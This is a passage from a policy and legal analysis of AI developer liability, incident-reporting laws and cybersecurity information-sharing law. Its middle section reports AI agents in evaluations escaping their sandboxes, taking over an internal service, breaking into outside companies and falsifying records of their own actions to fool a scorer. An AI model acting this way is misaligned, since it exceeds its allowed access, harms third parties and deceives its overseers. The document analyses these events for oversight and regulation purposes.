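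A federal court in California examined the same four documents and disagreed. Berman (2026), in *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged*, explains that the decision depended on the survival of earlier drafts. Nobody had destroyed evidence, and the plaintiffs could find any changes by comparing versions, so the court upheld the privilege but ordered Meta to hand over the drafts it had not yet produced. A state court in Los Angeles also sided with Meta, holding that privilege covers advice about the direction of future research and whether to publish it, as long as nobody destroys the evidence or conceals it in litigation.

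The District's highest court declined to overturn Williams's order in July 2026, according to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026). In August, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge in a trial of several states' claims against Meta, went further than the other California judges. She said that a lawyer's comments on ongoing research were business advice and therefore not privileged, though she would consider each communication separately and did protect one document. Even if a lawyer's instruction to change a report was privileged, a researcher could generally testify about what the original contained, according to Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026). Five days later, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle with 47 states, which ended the trial before a verdict (Ortutay, *Meta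 reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026).

The judges disagreed about the lawyers' advice, but none of them let Meta hide the research itself. An AI developer whose lawyer softens an evaluation report should expect a court to see the earlier draft. The Los Angeles ruling leaves a larger gap, because under it a lawyer may privately advise a company not to run a study at all. A developer that never tests half-finished nursing notes has no draft that a court could order it to produce.

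### Repairs and warnings after an injury

A developer might also fear that fixing the fault will look like an admission. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, if someone takes a measure that would have made an earlier injury less likely, the injured person can't use it to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. So if a child is poisoned in May and the developer adds a filter in June, the family can't tell a federal jury that the filter proves the model was defective.

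The rule has several limits:

- **Timing.** It protects only measures taken after the injury in the lawsuit. If a second child falls ill in July, that child's family can use the June filter as evidence.
- **Other purposes.** A court may admit the repair to contradict a witness, or to show that a repair was feasible if the developer disputes this.
- **Investigations.** Several federal appeals courts have held that a report on what went wrong is not itself a remedial measure, so the rule may protect the filter but not the analysis behind it.
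- **Discovery.** The rule governs what a jury hears, not what the developer must hand over.

State courts have their own rules. California has a similar rule for negligence, but its Supreme Court held in 1974 that the rule doesn't apply to strict product liability, under which a company is liable for a defective product even if it was careful. The court thought a mass producer was unlikely to leave a defect in place, and risk many more lawsuits, to keep evidence of a repair out of one case. That reasoning is reasonable for a developer with thousands of customers but less reassuring to a start-up that one verdict could bankrupt.

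### The lawsuits against AI companies

Many of the current American cases are in California's courts. According to the National Law Review, the San Francisco Superior Court coordinated twelve suits in February 2026 alleging that ChatGPT had caused psychological harm and encouraged suicide, and that OpenAI had released it without adequate safety testing. By December 1 there were 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

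A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would take it outside strict product liability. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* explains that in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida treated another company's chatbot app as a product so far as the claims concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed. If OpenAI wins the argument, the plaintiffs will rely more on negligence, and evidence of what the company knew will matter more.

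Several suits concern medical advice. None of the allegations below is a court finding.

| Case | What the plaintiffs allege |
|---|---|
| Parents of Sam Nelson, filed May 2026 | ChatGPT encouraged Nelson, 19, to take Xanax for nausea caused by the herbal product kratom, and the drugs combined with alcohol killed him |
| A Florida pastor, July 2026 | ChatGPT's inaccurate advice delayed treatment until the pastor had a massive pulmonary embolism |
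| Parents of a woman with epilepsy, October 2026 | ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping their daughter alive |

The details of the Nelson case come from Insurance Journal's *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose* (2026), and those of the other two from Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* and *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. The accusation over Nelson's death, as quoted in Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose*, includes the claim that OpenAI knew people were using ChatGPT as "a de facto medical triage system". Usage records and internal tests would be an obvious way to prove or disprove that claim.

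OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on October 14. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the complaints cite OpenAI's own admissions about an incident involving its agents and Hugging Face. A company lawyer could fairly cite this as proof that candour carries legal risk. But the states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming its products were safe when they were not, and also of testing too little. Disclosing less would not have answered either charge, and might have strengthened the first.

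European law is moving in plaintiffs' favour. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Courts will be able to order a company to disclose relevant evidence once an injured person presents a plausible case. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company can show otherwise. A company could therefore harm its defence more by withholding a test result than by disclosing it.

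### Who pays, and what a warning changes

A contract between companies can determine which of them eventually bears the cost of a lawsuit, but it can't take away a poisoned child's right to sue, because the child never signed it. A developer may supply its model without guarantees, limit its liability to the fees a customer has recently paid, and restrict its use for medical decisions. It may also require an indemnity, a promise by the downstream provider to cover the developer's losses if someone sues over the finished product. The downstream provider can ask its clinics for similar promises. Risk can therefore end up with the company that has the least bargaining power, which may also know the least about the model.

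These clauses have limits. A small software company's indemnity is worth little if the company can't pay. California law also prevents a company from using a contract to escape responsibility for its own fraud or wilful injury, and the state's Supreme Court confirmed in 2025 that this applies even to clauses that only cap damages for wilful injury. If the developer deliberately concealed the dosing fault, the maker of the clinic product could argue that the cap doesn't apply.

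A good warning can protect the developer better than such a clause. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), an asbestos case, the California Supreme Court held that a supplier can meet its duty to end users if it adequately warns the company that buys from it, and actually and reasonably relies on that company to pass the warning on. It is uncertain whether courts will apply this to AI models, but the reasoning fits a developer that can't contact a clinic's patients. A warning that "outputs may be inaccurate" would probably not be adequate once the developer knows that a particular kind of note produces an overdose.

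Once the warning arrives, the maker of the clinic product also knows about the danger, and a jury will ask what it did next. Some companies may therefore prefer not to hear about uncertain faults, especially if their contracts make them pay for the consequences. A developer could also send so many vague warnings that customers can't tell which ones matter, then blame them for missing the important one.

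Better contracts would reduce both problems. The developer could promise to confirm serious faults before reporting them when time allows, rank faults by severity, and help repair them. The companies could agree that a warning is not an admission of fault between them and does not by itself change who pays. That agreement wouldn't bind an injured patient, but it would give the companies one less reason to withhold information from each other.

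### The dose in court

Suppose the evaluator reports the dangerous dose in March, a child is poisoned in May, and the family sues. The court would probably treat the developer's records as follows.

| Record | Can the family obtain it? | Can the jury see it? |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator's report from routine testing | Yes | Probably, at least to show what the developer knew |
| The developer's request for legal advice about the report | No | No |
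| An analysis made for the lawsuit at a lawyer's request | Usually not | Usually not |
| A warning sent to the maker of the clinic product in April | Yes | Yes, and the developer may want them to |
| A filter added in June | Yes | Not to prove fault in federal court, but possibly in a strict liability claim in California |

The developer can do little to withhold the March report, since the evaluator has a copy and routine tests are not protected as work product. But its actions in April can still affect the case. If it sends a specific warning and the maker of the clinic product ignores it, much of the blame may shift to that company. If it sends nothing, the family can show that the developer had weeks to prevent the poisoning and gave no warning.

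The developer has less legal reason to tell a rival whose model may give the same dose, because the message could come out in a lawsuit and would not count as a warning to the developer's own customers. The developer can reduce the risk by sending only the note's wording and the model's answer, without opinions about cause or fault. If it has already warned its customers, that message adds very little to what a plaintiff could prove.

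## Duties to report incidents to governments

A developer that fears a lawsuit may not disclose a failure unless the law requires it to. California, New York, Illinois and the EU now have reporting laws for the most powerful AI models. A legal duty to report overrides any confidentiality agreement a company has signed.

A duty to report overrides confidentiality obligations only for the companies, authorities and events that the duty covers. California's duty, for example, applies to developers, so it doesn't release an evaluator from an NDA.

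### What SB 53 requires

Under SB 53, frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. The definition, in the statutory text on Counsel Stack, covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
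- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.

Catastrophic risk means a risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, the same narrow definition as in SB 53's whistleblower rules. Deception is therefore the only kind of incident a developer must report before anyone is harmed.

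The developer must report the incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to report. The report can be brief, but it must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Members of the public can file reports through the same confidential portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, but only developers are required to.

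Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services may pass them to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, according to the reporting provisions on Counsel Stack. That list does not include other developers, downstream providers or the organisations that the incident harmed. From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must also produce an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information, from which a clinic might learn how many incidents developers had reported but not which models were involved.

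These provisions govern what officials do with a report, but they don't stop the developer from publishing the same facts on the day it files. If a developer says it can't discuss an incident with customers because it has reported the incident to California, the customers should ask which rule forbids the discussion.

### New York, Illinois and the EU

New York and Illinois have followed California closely. Dunne (2026) describes the three state laws as an apparently coordinated set with shared definitions, in which New York adds an oversight office and Illinois adds a yearly check by an independent auditor. Illinois's law, which the governor signed on July 6, 2026, closely mirrors California's framework, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). This similarity makes compliance easier, but any gap in California's definition of an incident is likely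 to exist in the other two states' laws.

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents. The Act sets no fixed deadline for these reports, but its voluntary Code of Practice does. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code, and Meta has refused.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Onward sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, most of which require death, injury or catastrophic harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life or of serious injury | Office of Emergency Services | Legislature, Governor, federal government and state agencies, plus an anonymised annual report |
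| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | 72 hours after determining that one has occurred | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The office issues annual reports |
| EU AI Act | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights law | Without undue delay | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Confidential under Article 78, which leaves room for warnings |
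| EU Code of Practice | As in the Act, with serious cybersecurity breaches listed separately | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | As in the Act | As in the Act |

None of these rules would require the developer to report the dangerous dose when the evaluator finds it. SB 53 probably wouldn't apply even if a child died, because nobody lost control of the model and a single death is far below the threshold for a catastrophe. The EU rules probably would apply in that case, if the model counts as one with systemic risk. American medical device law is broader in one respect, because manufacturers must report a malfunction that would likely cause death or serious injury if it happened again. If the clinic assistant is a medical device, its maker may therefore have to tell the Food and Drug Administration before any patient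 is hurt.

### The Hugging Face incident

The most important test of these laws so far came in July 2026, when AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation escaped their sealed test environment and broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal research model that the company never meant to release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, also took part. The agents, which were trying to pass the evaluation, obtained credentials and some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that the test would show the models' full capabilities.

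| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents gain internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. Around this time, an OpenAI team notices an agent doing this and using an improvised message board |
| June 27 | An alert leads OpenAI's responders to the cybersecurity evaluation. On-call staff advise that they don't need to stop it |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders discover that agents have taken administrator-level control of an internal service, and take it offline |
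| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity evaluations |
| July 11–13 | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the breach without knowing its source |
| July 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the breach affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19–20 | After another alert, OpenAI connects its agents to the breach and tells Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public |
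| July 30 | Anthropic discloses three incidents of its own |
| August 5 | Meta says that one of its models hacked another company |
| August 26 | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports |

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs on July 23 and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April. In each, a Claude model had entered the systems of a real organisation during a test that should have had no internet access. Anthropic notified the organisations on July 27. It could reach only two of them at first, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

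The internet access was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the evaluator whose test environment Anthropic was using. Irregular also inadvertently let Meta's model get online, according to Fortune (2026). A fault in an evaluator's test environment can therefore affect several developers, and all of the evaluator's clients need to hear about it. The published accounts don't show whether Irregular warned Meta or Meta found the problem itself.

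Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) dates Meta's admission to August 5. Fortune credits the news site The Information with breaking the story, so Meta's disclosure may have been less voluntary than Anthropic's. Mission Local adds that Reuters later tied OpenAI to a separate incident in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed, in which agents hijacked a German website.

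### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. They spent six days at the company and took no payment, though they accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

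OpenAI limited the investigation to June 26 through July 13, which excluded the warning signs in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The investigation also didn't cover how OpenAI had investigated the incident or what it planned to fix. The report is 91 pages long, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). It explains what the agents did in great detail but, because of these limits, doesn't cover whether staff should have stopped them in June. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the researchers did a good job but barely touched on OpenAI's organisational failures.

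The contract let the investigators describe the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. They quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning in their private report, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30 to protect its intellectual property. The investigators wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report noted it.

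California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has opened an investigation that could cover what OpenAI knew and when. An official with legal powers has a major advantage over an invited evaluator because the official doesn't have to accept the company's choice of dates.

### Did SB 53 cover the incident?

At an Assembly hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the state Office of Emergency Services testified that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" for a report and that the companies' disclosures had been voluntary (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). When Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked whether the state's portal had received any reports, Snow didn't answer directly.

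The officials' conclusion is clearly right for most of the definition. The categories for tampering with weights and for loss of control require a death or an injury, and no published account mentions either. The agents did evade their developer's control and carry out a cyberattack without human supervision, both of which appear in the definition of catastrophic risk, but nothing published suggests that the damage came close to $1 billion.

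The deception category is harder to dismiss. The law's exclusion for evaluations applies only to this category, and only to evaluations designed to elicit deception against the developer. OpenAI designed this one to measure whether a model could find and exploit a software flaw. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exclusion too broadly when it reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

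Wijk and colleagues also found evidence of deception. Agents had studied how to falsify, edit or delete the records of their own actions, because they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read them. About 7% of the records that the investigators evaluated contained small, successful falsifications. The agents also got around the network controls meant to keep them offline, so it would be less convincing for OpenAI to argue that fooling a scorer is cheating on a test and doesn't subvert the company's "controls or monitoring".

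The deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", and OpenAI's best argument is probably that it did not. The research model was a prototype without the safeguards that customers' versions have. OpenAI later found that models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this evaluation when run with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. But in its own report, OpenAI calls the agents' abilities "a critical shift in the security landscape", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they revealed no material increase in risk.

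So a developer acting in good faith could have decided either way, and the law leaves that first decision to the developer. Snow also testified 16 days before the public learned about the falsified records. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. That is true, but it doesn't explain why the deception category did not apply to this incident.

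### Why the warnings came late

No law or contract appears to have delayed the first public warning. Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it, and OpenAI did not know that its agents had attacked anyone. OpenAI then found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and Hugging Face's investigation turned up the address of an OpenAI server. The two companies compared their evidence on July 20, and OpenAI made its announcement the next day. Anthropic's delay was much longer, about three months for the earliest incidents, but it was also because the company did not know about them, and it published within a week of finding out.

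OpenAI staff saw signs of trouble in May, in June and again on July 5, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the importance of the message board. The company accepts that, in hindsight, some of these signs could have triggered an earlier response.

A reporting deadline doesn't solve this problem by itself, because the reporting period usually starts when the company discovers an incident. Suppose SB 53 had covered any unauthorised escape from a test environment and the alert of June 27 had counted as discovery. Its 15-day deadline would have fallen on July 12, during the attack on Hugging Face. New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on June 30, which might have given officials time to ask why the evaluation was still running. But they would have had to recognise from the report a danger that OpenAI's own responders had missed.

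Legal caution and confidentiality probably had more effect on the details that came out later. OpenAI's outside lawyers hired the security company CrowdStrike to help them, much as Capital One's lawyers had hired Mandiant. That arrangement may protect some of CrowdStrike's analysis from disclosure in a lawsuit. Anthropic withheld most of its test records to protect the organisations its models had entered. Neither decision kept the public from learning that the incidents had happened.

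OpenAI's public announcement also prompted Anthropic to search its own records, which brought three organisations' intrusions to light. A confidential report to California under SB 53 might not have done so, because the state could have told the Legislature or a federal agency, but the law specifies no way to inform Anthropic. Both companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, whose sharing agreement seems broad enough to cover the warning signs of May and June. Since Anthropic dates its review from the public announcement, either OpenAI didn't use that channel earlier or what it shared didn't prompt a search.

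### Proposals after the incident

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that on August 21 OpenAI asked the state to extend the law to frontier models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor those models for potential serious incidents. The proposal would define such an incident as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

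The duty to monitor is a good idea because without one, a developer can avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them. The proposed definition would cover what happened to Hugging Face, and it doesn't require anyone to be injured. But it may not cover agents that take over the developer's own systems, as OpenAI's had done by July 5. That was the clearest warning OpenAI had, and a law meant to prevent the next attack should require developers to report such takeovers. OpenAI's emphasis on models in training also obscures a bigger gap in SB 53, which is that most of its triggers require physical injury or a catastrophe. The law clearly covers some unreleased models already, since its reporting form has a question about internal use.

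SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, had a broader trigger. It would have given developers 72 hours to report that a model had acted autonomously in ways no user had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, who also wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that it would have covered the Hugging Face incident. He is probably right, although OpenAI could have disputed that the incident increased the risk, as it can under SB 53.

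Newsom has since moved closer to Wiener's original approach. In *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the Governor of California's office announced recommendations on November 18 to expand incident reporting, set mandatory safety standards and require independent checks throughout a model's development. They would also let the state order a company to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. Newsom had already signed laws creating a framework for independent organisations that verify AI safety and a state registry of AI auditors. The new recommendations are not law, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the next governor and the Legislature will decide what happens to them. The announcement's summary also doesn't say which incidents developers would have to report.

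*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), defends SB 53's basic approach, in which developers design their own safety practices and the government checks their claims. It calls on California to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and treats the sorting of incoming reports as one of the choices that will shape the law for years. One of the report's writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, and another Anthropic.

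Sorting reports matters because a broader law would produce many more of them. METR has documented 44 cases in which AI agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. This division is sensible because an agency could read 44 short notices but would struggle to investigate every case as thoroughly as the Hugging Face incident.

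### How broad should the trigger be?

The Frontier Model Forum warns that broad reporting duties discourage companies from sharing voluntarily, and it would exempt most near misses. Events in the summer of 2026 give the Forum's view some support. With no clear duty to report, OpenAI and Anthropic published far more than SB 53's form requires. Bauer-Kahan, who criticized SB 53 at the hearing, thought their voluntary accounts were probably more helpful than reports under the law would have been. Anthropic might also have been slower to search 141,006 test runs if each discovery had exposed it to a penalty.

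Wijk and colleagues similarly worried that a harsh report might deter developers from inviting outsiders after the next incident. They acknowledge that this worry affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Their admission supports both sides, because it shows how easily companies could withdraw their cooperation and that relying on cooperation can influence what the public reads.

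But the disclosures were less voluntary than they look. Hugging Face had already announced the breach and had the address of an OpenAI server in its evidence, so OpenAI had little reason to expect to stay anonymous. The public did not learn of the attack on the German website until journalists reported it, or of OpenAI's internal warning signs until after the attack on Hugging Face. There are only a few cases, but in them companies were most open about incidents that outsiders had discovered or were likely to discover. A reporting duty is most valuable for incidents that outsiders are unlikely to discover.

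A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would go much further than SB 53. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, three of the bill's four reporting triggers require no harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights, deception of the developer outside a test designed to elicit it, and loss of control. The Hugging Face attack would clearly have qualified as a loss of control, and the takeover that OpenAI discovered on July 5 probably would have too.

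The Forum's objection is strongest against a law that makes companies report every odd test result. It is much weaker against a duty to report when a model escapes its test environment, takes control of the developer's systems or enters someone else's. These events are serious enough to justify a short notice within 72 hours, even if nobody is hurt, with the full analysis to follow. To avoid punishing the companies that look hardest for incidents, the state could penalise failure to monitor or report and promise not to treat the notice itself as an admission of fault. Reporting unusual results that stay inside the test could remain voluntary.

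SB 53 should also require companies to tell the victims of an incident. OpenAI informed Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, and Anthropic contacted the affected organisations three days after identifying its incidents, but the law's reporting provisions didn't require either company to do this. If an AI agent steals an organisation's passwords, the organisation can change them within minutes of being told, long before a state official has read the report.

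## Protected sharing in cybersecurity

In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits and antitrust claims when they share technical details of computer attacks with each other. Congress passed the Act because companies were withholding those details, for reasons much like the ones AI developers now give for not discussing flaws in their models.

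### Why the agencies' statement wasn't enough

Attackers often use the same method on many targets, so the first victim may have details that could protect the rest, such as the internet address an attack came from or the software flaw it used. But when security staff asked to share those details, company lawyers saw several risks. Sharing them with competitors might look like collusion. Network records can contain customers' private messages, and privacy laws restrict when companies can disclose those. If the company reported the attack to the government, a journalist might obtain the report through a public records request, or a regulator might use it against the company.

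In an April 2014 joint statement quoted by Just Security, the Justice Department and the FTC acknowledged that some companies hesitated to share cyber threat information because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust law. The agencies said they did "not believe that antitrust is – or should be – a roadblock" to legitimate sharing. They reasoned that details of a cyber threat are usually technical and very different from the prices and business plans that help competitors collude. The details of most jailbreaks are also technical and very different from that kind of business information.

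But agency guidance doesn't bind private plaintiffs or the states, and this statement dealt only with antitrust, so it didn't reassure lawyers worried about privacy or public records. Congress passed the Act 20 months later. According to Just Security, the Act may not have changed much about what antitrust law allowed, but it made the law far clearer. Clearer law helps a lawyer who has to approve a warning within the hour.

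### What the Act protects

The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) sets out the two kinds of information the Act covers. A "cyber threat indicator" is information needed to describe or identify such things as a security vulnerability, a way to defeat a security control, or the harm an incident caused. A "defensive measure", such as a rule that blocks messages from an attacker's address, detects, prevents or reduces a threat or vulnerability.

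The U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* lets any organisation outside the federal government share cyber threat indicators and defensive measures with any other such organisation, or with the government, "notwithstanding any other provision of law". This permission is very broad, but recipients must obey lawful restrictions set by the sender. So a bank that learned of a faulty payment tool from an examiner's letter probably couldn't rely on this provision to share the information if banking secrecy rules prohibited it.

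The Act gives private companies strong protection from lawsuits. The U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024) requires courts to "promptly" dismiss a claim against a company for sharing or receiving an indicator in line with the Act. The July 2026 AI bill modelled on the Act might not end lawsuits as early, because companies would have to prove their good faith. The immunity covers sharing but not any failings the shared information reveals, so customers can still sue a company that left their data unprotected. The Act does not require anyone to share information or act on a warning.

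The antitrust exemption lets competitors exchange indicators and defensive measures and help one another prevent, investigate or contain an attack. Under the U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption*, it doesn't permit price-fixing, boycotts, or exchanges of customer lists or competitive plans.

Several protections apply once the government has the information:

- Officials must withhold it from anyone who asks for it under federal, state or local public records laws.
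- The company keeps any trade secret protection it had, and any legal privilege, which it could otherwise lose by giving the material to an agency.
- Regulators may not use it to regulate the company's lawful activities or to bring an enforcement action over them, though those with specific authority over cybersecurity may draw on it when they write rules for computer systems.

The Act doesn't extend the privilege rule to exchanges between companies, so a developer should still leave its lawyer's analysis out of a warning to a rival. The Act also lets the government use shared information to respond to a specific threat of death or serious injury, and to prosecute certain crimes, including fraud and trade secret theft.

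### What companies must do in return

A company's sharing must be for a cybersecurity purpose, and the company must protect the information from unauthorised access. Before sharing an indicator, it must remove personal information that it knows identifies someone and that isn't directly related to the threat. It can do this by hand or with software. If an attacker sent a hospital a false invoice, for example, the hospital could share the attacker's email address but would normally have to remove the name of a patient mentioned in the message.

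A company that reports electronically to the federal government normally gets the liability protection only if it uses the Department of Homeland Security's official channel. There are exceptions for following up on an earlier report and for discussing a threat with the company's own regulator. An engineer who emails a friend at another agency may therefore leave the company without protection.

The Act's most important limit for AI evaluators is that it leaves contracts in force, including NDAs and terms of service. It also preserves trade secret rights. An evaluator that has promised a developer to keep a vulnerability secret can't use the Act to break that promise. The Act can remove a legal deterrent and overrides some legal prohibitions, but it does almost nothing about prohibitions that a company accepted by contract.

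Unlike the July 2026 bill, the Act states that it doesn't limit disclosures that were already lawful, so companies can still share other findings under ordinary law.

### Two lapses and a December deadline

Congress wrote the Act to expire after ten years and failed to renew it in time. Its protections lapsed from October 1 to November 12, 2025, and again from January 31 to February 3, 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). The February renewal lasted until September 30. A stopgap funding law then extended the Act to December 11, and it was still in force on December 5, 2026.

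Lawyers disagree about whether the Act protects what companies shared during the lapses. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, from the law firm Wiley, describes the February renewal as retroactive to the original expiry date. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* explains that Congress replaced the end date in the statute. This supports Wiley's reading, because the text now shows one unbroken period. But the lapse dates come from guidance by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of Homeland Security that runs the sharing programme. A company sued over a warning it sent in October 2025 might have to argue in court that the Act applied.

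A lapse removes the special protections from new exchanges but doesn't make sharing illegal. Ordinary law then applies to those exchanges, and Mayer Brown's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* (2025) describes the resulting uncertainty. Information shared before a lapse stays protected.

The delay has little to do with the Act's contents. Rand Paul, the Republican chair of the Senate's homeland security committee, has refused to allow a long renewal without an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has sponsored two bills to extend the Act to 2035 and accuses Paul of confusing the law with the agency CISA, which has the same initials.

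The House included an extension to 2035 in its version of the annual defence bill, and 35 industry groups asked negotiators in November to keep it. If they don't, the next Congress may take up the matter. Starks (2026) reports in *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity* that Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. Roll Call had suggested that a Democratic Senate might negotiate a version that deals with AI, although Peters is retiring.

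The uncertainty seems to have done limited damage so far. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing. He thought the Act's uncertain status might have discouraged new organisations from starting. That is plausible, because a company that already has contracts, contacts and a routine for sharing needs less reassurance than one whose lawyers are considering the question for the first time. Most AI companies outside the Frontier Model Forum are new to it.

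### Did companies share more?

The best figures come from Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service that CISA created in 2016. Participants' computers send threat indicators to the service, which passes them to the other participants in machine-readable form. *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a report by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, tracks who took part and how much the service shared.

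| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1.7 million |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 million |

The number of items shared fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, mainly because one federal agency that had supplied about 9 million items stopped taking part. It recovered in 2024, mainly because one private cybersecurity platform joined that March. That platform supplied 89% of the items in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in the federal collection. The number of participants barely recovered, and in 2024 it was still 65% below its peak.

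The Act's protections stayed essentially the same throughout, so they can't explain these swings. The inspector general blames reliance on a few large contributors and CISA's weak efforts to recruit and keep participants. An earlier audit reached a similar conclusion about recruitment, according to FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*. Money alone didn't solve the problem either. CISA spent $31 million on information sharing in 2021 and $35 million in 2022 but couldn't give auditors a detailed breakdown, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve threat sharing program issues*. The automated service now costs about $1 million a month.

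The number of indicators is also a poor measure of whether they stopped any attacks. In 2022, DHS OIG found that CISA had made limited progress in improving the quality of the information. Private companies that spoke to the inspector general's office for the 2025 report called the service useful. But only 10 of the 135 participants the office approached gave feedback, and those who valued the service were probably more likely to reply.

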